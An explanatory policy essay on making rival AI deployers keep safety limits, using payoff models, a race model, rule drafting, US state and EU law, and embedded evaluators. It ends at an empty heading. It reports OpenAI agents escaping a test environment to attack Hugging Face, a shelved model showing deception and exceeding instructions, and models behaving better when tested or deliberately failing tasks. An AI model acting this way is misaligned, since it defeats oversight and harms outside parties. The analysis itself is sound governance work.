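# Enforcing AI safety among competing deployers: verification, hardware controls, liability, insurance, procurement, treaties and sanctions

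## Why competing deployers cut safety, and what enforcement has to change

Enforcing artificial intelligence (AI) safety among competing deployers means making rival organisations keep safety limits on the powerful AI systems they run. A deployer is a company or state that uses an AI system internally or provides it to customers. Often it is also the developer, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT and Anthropic is for Claude. Safety limits tend to add expense or delay, so a deployer that accepts them can fall behind one that does not. Proposed remedies include inspectors inside companies, controls built into chips, legal liability, compulsory insurance, purchasing conditions, treaties and sanctions.

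A constrained system is an AI system that its deployer runs under such limits, which may include restricting who can use it, monitoring what it does, or delaying its release. Unconstrained deployment means running a comparable system without those limits. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. They depend on compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations, or by the number of chips used and how long they run.

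Open-weight models don't fit this account well. Their developers publish the learned parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Once copies are circulating, the developer can't recall them or make other people keep the limits it set.

### What the limits cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives figures for some of these burdens. The company published it in August 2026, a few weeks after disclosing that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored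 models. At that rate, a deployer with a fixed stock of chips would have room for about a sixth less work if it monitored everything. Monitoring also takes time. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Restricting access to a model or delaying its release also puts a deployer at a disadvantage. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for "a certain number of weeks", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). When the company released the model in September 2026, it kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

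These are OpenAI's own statements about its sacrifices, and it gains from a reputation for care. But these kinds of sacrifice are plausible, and the deployer bears them immediately, while much of the benefit of preventing an accident goes to other people, including rivals.

### Two firms and one rule

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell similar AI systems and have promised to keep to the same limits. The table gives illustrative earnings for each firm in an arbitrary unit.

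| | B constrained | B unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A unconstrained** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If one firm drops its safety limits while its rival keeps them, it does well by taking customers from the slower rival. If both drop their limits, neither takes customers from the other, and both suffer from accidents and the loss of public trust.

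Firm A earns more by dropping its safety limits, whatever firm B does. If B keeps its limits, A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its limits, A earns 4 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping them. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop their limits and earn 4 each, when they would have earned 10 each by keeping them. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies.

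Enforcement changes the sums. Let p be the chance that someone discovers and proves a breach, and L the total loss that the deployer then suffers from fines, damages, lost contracts or lost supplies. A firm that goes by average outcomes expects a breach to cost it p × L. Breaking the rule against a complying rival is then worth 14 − p × L, and keeping it is worth 10, so the limits hold once

p × L > 4.

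If p is 0.25, L must exceed 16, which is more than the firm earns from the breach. If p is 0.05, L must exceed 80.

A regime that falls short of the threshold can leave the careful firm worse off than no regime. If p × L = 3, a firm facing a complying rival still breaks the rule, because it earns 11 instead of 10. But a firm whose rival has already broken the rule now prefers to comply, because it earns 2 instead of 4 − 3 = 1. The result can be a stable outcome in which one firm breaks the rule and is sometimes penalized, while the other complies and earns 2. With no penalty, the careful firm would have dropped its limits too and earned 4.

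Inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly convict a complying firm with probability q, compliance is worth only 10 − q × L and the condition becomes (p − q) × L > 4. A false-alarm rate of 0.05 raises the required penalty from 16 to 20. A firm also cannot lose more than it has, so if everything it could forfeit comes to 20, no penalty will deter it once p falls below 0.2. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could cause.

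Rivals can also punish each other without a regulator if they compete repeatedly. If B would respond to a breach by permanently dropping its own limits, A gains 4 once by breaching and loses 6 in every later year. Complying is then better for A as long as it values each year's earnings at no less than 40% of the previous year's. OpenAI added something like this threat to its safety framework in April 2025. The company said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. The clause may deter rivals, but it also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements. Such retaliation works only if B can see the breach and A does not expect the advantage it gains to settle the contest.

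### If firms would rather comply

The dilemma depends on a lone firm without limits earning more (14) than it would if both firms complied (10). Suppose it earns 8 instead, perhaps because an accident would ruin it or because its customers would leave. A then does best by complying if B complies (10 against 8) and by dropping its limits if B does not (4 against 2). Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, with both firms constrained or neither, and a firm's choice depends on what it believes the other will do. With these numbers, A should comply if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply.

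Here each firm wants to keep the rule as long as the other does, so procedures that give each credible information about the other's compliance may be enough to hold the limits in place without penalties. But a false report of a breach can lead both firms to abandon the rule.

Company leaders have lately talked as if they were in an assurance game. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). At a staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In late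 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Such talk is weak evidence, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also gains from its rival's restraint, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has reason to call for everyone to show restraint. A single firm with prisoner's dilemma preferences can also undermine cooperation in an assurance game, because if firm A expects firm B to break the rule regardless, A will drop its limits too. When a regime's designers don't know the firms' real preferences, planning for the dilemma is safer. If the firms turn out to want compliance, the penalty will seldom be needed.

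### The race model

The two-firm table leaves out how far a firm cuts its precautions, how many rivals it has and what it knows about them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes all three in a model where n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

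A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters, so skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, while a team can get far by skimping on precautions when μ is small. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

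The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. If a team shaves a small amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams, more enmity and a smaller role for skill all push safety down.

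When all teams know each other's capabilities, the gap Δ between the top two determines how far the leader cuts safety. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. Once the leader's safety is down to Δ/e, the extra danger cancels what the runner-up would gain by winning, and the leader can stop cutting. The leader therefore takes large risks when the runner-up is close behind. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the large risks.

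Putting numbers into the three formulas for the chance of disaster gives a sense of the effects:

| Teams, enmity and role of skill | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

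The first row shows that knowledge of capabilities, whether a team's own or its rivals', can increase the danger, a result that surprised the model's makers. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know neither. Full openness is more dangerous than private knowledge in some settings, but it is safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners can win the race.

In the model, the dangerous knowledge is about how capable a rival is. Cooperation in an assurance game depends on knowing whether a rival keeps its promises, which the model doesn't address because it contains no rule and no inspector. I therefore don't think it is an argument against inspection. Its lesson for regime design is that an inspector should report compliance and disclose as little as possible about how close a company is to its next advance.

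That separation will be hard to keep if the rules refer to capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) describes a proposal by Altman and Brockman that would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It also reports that OpenAI has published its own record on that measure. A common measure helps to define a rule, but it also lets every competitor see how it compares with the others. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy gets in the way of the trust that agreements need.

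The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has a single race with a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release one AI system after another, and a company in second place can do harm too. The directions of the effects are easier to believe. In every version of the race, lower enmity makes the outcome safer, which matters for treaties.

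### Competition that rewards safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

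In the two-firm table, this pressure lowers the 14, the payoff to a lone rule-breaker. If losing staff and customers reduces that payoff by 3, the gain from breaking the rules shrinks from 4 to 1, and a much smaller penalty will deter a breach. If the reduction is more than 4, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to comply if the other does. The argument is therefore compatible with enforcement, because the pressure it describes makes enforcement easier.

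The strength of this force is uncertain. The evidence for it is the recollection of an executive whose company recruits on its reputation for safety, and Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The effect also works better for the leading company, so a company pursuing it speeds up the field. Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and outsiders can hardly see when a company cuts its monitoring of a model it uses internally.

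OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) makes the related argument that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust, so widespread adoption requires safeguards. That may well be right for the industry as a whole. But public trust in AI benefits a company whether or not it keeps its own safeguards, so it does not change the company's gain from breach.

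Companies sometimes hold back a model on their own. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

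The decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer event, and that competitors had strong reasons to exploit the gap. However, OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it lost time but kept most of its investment. Investors had also been reacting badly to reports of unsafe models, so caution may have been partly in OpenAI's financial interest.

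The case refutes the claim that no company will ever restrain itself unilaterally. But it is only one decision, which OpenAI made using its own tests and its own standard. Nobody outside the company could have required it or could stop OpenAI from deciding differently next time. Jackson credited OpenAI for the choice but called it "idiotic" to rely on such companies to keep making it.

### The request to slow down together

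Many people inside the companies share that doubt. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that the automation of AI research might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

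*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Simon Willison later recorded a total of 1,324. Nearly half of the first day's signatories worked for Anthropic, which had already called in June for the world to have the option of slowing down. But the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too, as did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. A sceptic could reply that leading companies stand to gain from a rule that slows their followers. The signatories were also volunteers, so we cannot infer from the list what the average employee thinks.

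Jain also signed the statement, two months before GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. The two are consistent because a company can hold back one model for a while, whereas the statement concerns the pace of the whole frontier, which no company can slow by itself while its rivals keep advancing. Lehane expects open-weight models to approach today's frontier and become broadly available. If they do, an agreement among a handful of American companies will cover a shrinking share of the systems that matter.

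### What each mechanism acts on

Experts Nolan consulted said the laboratories want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In the terms of the two-firm example, a limit holds when p × L exceeds the gain from breaching it. Each enforcement mechanism affects at least one of these three quantities.

| Mechanism | Acts mainly on | How |
|---|---|---|
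| A rule with a definite test | p | Inspectors and courts can prove a breach |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | p | They see internal use that outsiders cannot |
| Checks on data centres across borders | p | States learn whether rivals keep to agreed limits |
| Controls built into chips | Gain from breach, p | A chip can block a forbidden use, or report where it is and what it runs |
| Liability | L | Courts make deployers pay for the harm they cause |
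| Compulsory insurance | Gain from breach, p | Premiums charge for risk in advance, and insurers have a reason to inspect |
| Purchasing conditions | Gain from breach, L | Buyers favour constrained systems and drop suppliers that break the rule |
| Treaties | p, L | States consent to inspection and agree how to answer a breach |
| Penalties for those who stay outside | Gain from breach, L | Members withhold trade, chips or market access |

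Because the detection probability p and the penalty L multiply, even a large penalty cannot make up for a p of zero. If a rule is so vague that nobody could prove a breach, p is zero, so the wording of the rule has to come first.

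## Writing a rule that can be checked

A checkable rule refers to something an outsider can observe and record, so that inspectors with the same evidence reach the same verdict. Nobody could enforce "Deploy only safe systems", because two competent inspectors could study the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, and an accused company could always find an expert to defend its judgment. However, anything an outsider can observe is only a proxy for danger, and a deployer under competitive pressure has reason to satisfy the proxy as cheaply as possible.

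### What a rule can measure

| Rule on | What someone measures | Who can measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | The developer from its logs, or an inspector from chips and running time | Dangerous models that are cheap to train |
| Tested capabilities | Scores on set tasks | The developer, a state agency or an outside evaluator | Abilities that nobody tested, or that the model hid |
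| Required safeguards | Whether named protections are running, and how well they resist attack | An evaluator with access to the live system | Dangers that the listed protections do not address |
| Internal procedures | Whether the company followed its documented process | An auditor | Bad decisions that followed the process |
| Incident reports | Events that meet a definition | The developer first, then whistleblowers and victims | Danger before the first incident, and incidents that nobody notices |

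Compute is the easiest of these to check. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days, which is hard to hide from anyone who can see the data center or its electricity bill. The developer also knows before training starts whether the rule will apply. But compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a count of training operations leaves out the ability a model gains when its user lets it work longer on each problem.

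Capability tests measure something closer to the harm, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a hacking task on one attempt may succeed if given fifty attempts or better tools. A developer that hopes to stay under a threshold therefore has a reason to test half-heartedly.

These rules work better in combination. Compute can determine which developers must take the tests, and the scores can determine which safeguards they need. Audits and incident reports then help show whether the safeguards are working.

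### Drafting one rule

Take the rule "no release of a model above a set cyber capability without specified safeguards". Almost every word in it needs a definition.

A rule should specify which version of a system it covers, because companies update their models often and what a system can do depends partly on the software around it. It should identify each version by a cryptographic hash of the model's parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes, and list the tools the model can use. It should also state what triggers a new test, such as any new tool or further training that uses more than 1% of the original training compute. Otherwise, a company could test a weak version and release a stronger one.

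Suppose an evaluator holds 20 secret tasks in which a model must break into a simulated company network, and the regulator worries about models that can succeed at a quarter or more of such tasks. If the rule is triggered at 5 successes, a quarter of the 20, a model with a true success rate of 25% would escape it about 41% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 3 cuts that error to 9%, but a much weaker model, with a true rate of 10%, would then trigger the rule 32% of the time. With 100 tasks and a trigger of 18, the two errors fall to about 4% and 1%, if success on one task does not make success on another more likely. A longer test can therefore raise the detection probability p and lower the false-alarm rate q, which reduces the penalty the regime needs.

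The rule must also set the number of attempts, the budget for each and the tools available. The evaluator should test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The tasks have to stay secret because the developer could otherwise train the model on them or train it to fail them.

"Deployment" is the most damaging term to define carelessly. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule about public release would not have applied. A better rule would treat a model as deployed at the earliest of three moments: when anyone outside the company can use it, when its parameters leave the company, or when staff run it outside a sealed test environment. The third condition would cover a model that writes the company's code or helps train its successor. Given the July attack, the rule also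 needs a way to test whether an environment is sealed.

The drafter can list the safeguards a company must install or set the result they must achieve. A list might include identity checks for users of hacking functions, monitoring of all agent activity and a pause within 30 minutes of an unresolved alarm, which is the limit OpenAI set for itself. Inspectors can check a list quickly, but a company can install every item badly. A result might be that professional testers, given 200 hours, cannot get the deployed system to complete any of the secret tasks. This is harder to fake but more expensive to check, so a sensible rule would require both the list and the result. Neither is much use for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Above the threshold, the rule therefore amounts to a ban on publishing weights, and the drafter should say so.

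The company should keep the hash, the training record, the full test transcripts, the safeguard settings and the date each group gained access. It should deposit the hash with the evaluator before deployment, so that an inspector can later compare the running model with the tested one.

Breach should depend on records and settings, without proof of harm or intent. A company breaks the rule if it deploys a version without a valid test, turns off a required safeguard for more than an hour without reporting it, or cannot produce the log. Counting a missing log as a breach stops a company from benefiting from poor records. Each day of breach should count separately, because otherwise a company could pay one fine and keep breaking the rule.

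### What current law requires

No law now in force contains a rule this specific. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York and Illinois later adopted these definitions almost word for word. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

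| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | The same, and register with the state | The same as New York, and an annual independent audit | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model |
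| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws require a large developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it, but none of them forbids releasing a dangerous model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. If the developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue.

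The company thus writes the rule that the state enforces against it. Prosecutors can test whether a company kept a promise to pause suspicious activity within 30 minutes, but they can do almost nothing with a promise of "appropriate monitoring", so a company that drafts carefully runs a greater legal risk. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

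All three states' laws cover internal use only partly. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a report on a new model while only its employees use it. The framework must still address risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments, normally every three months. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models from the developer's own account, but these laws give them no power to stop the work.

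The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, as well as death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, as the attack on Hugging Face apparently did, is reportable only if it fits the deception category, and lawyers could argue for months about whether it does. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm.

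The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration duty. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the fine for lacking one is $1,000 a day. Anyone can check whether a company has filed, because the state publishes the list. The list shows who is building frontier models but not how safely they do it.

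Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit that large developers must commission each year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking, and the state receives a redacted report. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also tests compliance with the developer's framework, so a developer can pass more easily by keeping that framework vague.

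The European duties concern the model more directly. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers to evaluate their models by standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to mitigate systemic risks from both development and use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the EU's AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

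The EU's rules also cover more internal use. A provider that builds a model into its own system can sometimes avoid these duties if it uses the model only for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes models with systemic risk from that exemption. It is less clear how the duties apply to a research model that is still being tested and is not yet part of a working system.

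How much Europe will use these powers is uncertain. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

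### What the fines can deter

The state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Even if discovery were certain (p = 1), that fine could deter only breaches worth less than $1 million to the developer. Every large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The biggest companies earn far more. A company with an illustrative $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

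The European maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For the same firm, 3% of turnover is $600 million. If p is 0.25, the expected fine is $150 million, or less than three days' revenue. A company that expected to gain a week's revenue by skipping a test would skip it.

In the two-firm example, if earnings are treated as annual revenue, a firm that breaks the rule alone earns 14. The maximum fine of 3% would cost it 0.42, while the breach gains it 4. A recall could cost the firm more than the fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of its sales, losing them for a year would cost 2.8, more than six times the maximum fine. Fines are only one part of L, and a prosecutor may be able to count several violations in one episode, but the state fines are still too small to deter a profitable breach on their own.

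Legislators considered larger fines. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, capped fines at 10% of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a training run that used $1 billion of compute, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the cap in SB 53.

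A daily fine is another way to raise L. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost $91 million. That is still under 0.5% of the $20 billion firm's revenue, but the firm could no longer make one payment and then keep violating the rule indefinitely.

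### Proposals for stronger rules

Amodei's November 2026 essay describing the "Race to the Top" also sets out five principles for federal legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. Some of the principles would be much easier to check than others.

Developers would assess risk whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. This rule governs procedure and applies from an early, definite point. State agencies or licensed outside organizations would also test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the danger were unacceptable, the government could block a model's release or its internal training or use. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed tests for models above a compute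 threshold and a power to block deployment. Extending that power to internal use closes the largest gap in the state laws. Companies would also have to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly the same access as an employee.

The remaining two principles concern speed and are harder to turn into rules. One is a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve later ones, and Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for such research. An inspector can check the dates in access logs, but would find it harder to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, or whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in training software has broken the rule.

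The other would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry. No single company can breach an industry-wide rate, so to turn this goal into a rule, a law would have to set a corresponding limit for each developer and choose a measure of capability that everyone accepts.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but calls Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

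Part of the suspicion comes from a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

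The critics have a good case on the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that catastrophe is imminent, it can lose even when a model has plainly failed its tests, and the company knows that in advance. The drafted hacking rule puts the burden on the company, which may not deploy without a valid test result. Licensing evaluators also matters, because a developer free to hire any evaluator can look for a lenient one. DLA Piper (2026) describes a different federal proposal, under which the government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. The November essay is closer to that proposal than to the leaked bill. It calls for licensed testers and an administrative process to decide on blocking.

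The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban doesn't have to specify safeguards, but it depends more on how it defines the prohibited system. Testing for superintelligence only after it exists would be too late, so the bill also prohibits systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Narrower traits would exempt more ordinary products but might catch a dangerous system too late. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would still have to define which work counts as recursive self-improvement.

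### How a compute threshold ages

A definition that is right when legislators pass it can be wrong a year later. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls at the same rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 13^t after t years. The table compares this with a threefold annual fall.

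| Years from now | Operations needed, 13-fold fall a year | Operations needed, threefold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a model that the state laws only just cover today would have an equally capable successor below the EU's threshold in about 11 months. Legislators would have to lower the threshold by about 19% every month to keep covering models that capable. At the slower rate, the successor would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

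The main assumption is that training compute falls as fast as cost. Epoch AI's example is the cost of running a model. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins can reduce such costs without changing the number of training operations, so the 13-fold column probably overstates the erosion. The rate for individual abilities also differs widely from the average. The science-test cost fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. A benchmark score also may not track the ability to do harm.

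Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any later modifications, but its definition does not mention compute used to train a separate model that supplied the training data. If chips keep getting cheaper, more developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and the rule will cover models well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones.

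California's legislators foresaw part of this. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. The revenue test is also a problem, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to publish a framework, but they will acquire dangerous abilities as these become cheaper. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and left the matter to future legislation.

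## Checking companies from the inside

A company holds most of the records that could prove it broke the hacking rule. Rivals need that evidence to trust each other's promises, but the records would also reveal how the company builds its models. An outside party could examine the evidence at each firm and tell the others only whether that firm kept its commitment.

### A verdict without the secrets

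Suppose firms A and B each promise to wait 14 days after training a model before using it for AI research, as Anthropic now does. An evaluator inside each firm compares the date when training ended with the first research use in the access log. The evaluator publishes the result as "kept", "broken" or "could not determine". Without the third result, a firm could hide a breach by withholding its logs. B learns that A waited, but not how large A's model is or what A trained it on. This arrangement is called reciprocal verification if each firm lets the evaluator in on condition that the other does too.

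Outside evaluators have to start work early in a model's development. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. Some dangers also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts of the attack support the conclusion.

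An evaluator also needs to report to someone who can act. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those executives could also dismiss an outside evaluator's warnings if no one else received them. Reporting to the board helps, but reporting to a regulator helps more because the board shares the company's commercial interest in a quick release.

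An evaluator that serves several rival companies becomes an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole a key for accessing public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Thieves would find less to steal from an evaluator that reads confidential records only on each company's own machines.

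METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk from AI agents that they used internally. The pilot shows that competitors will let the same outsider assess them, but it did not test whether any of them had followed a common rule.

### The three-step plan

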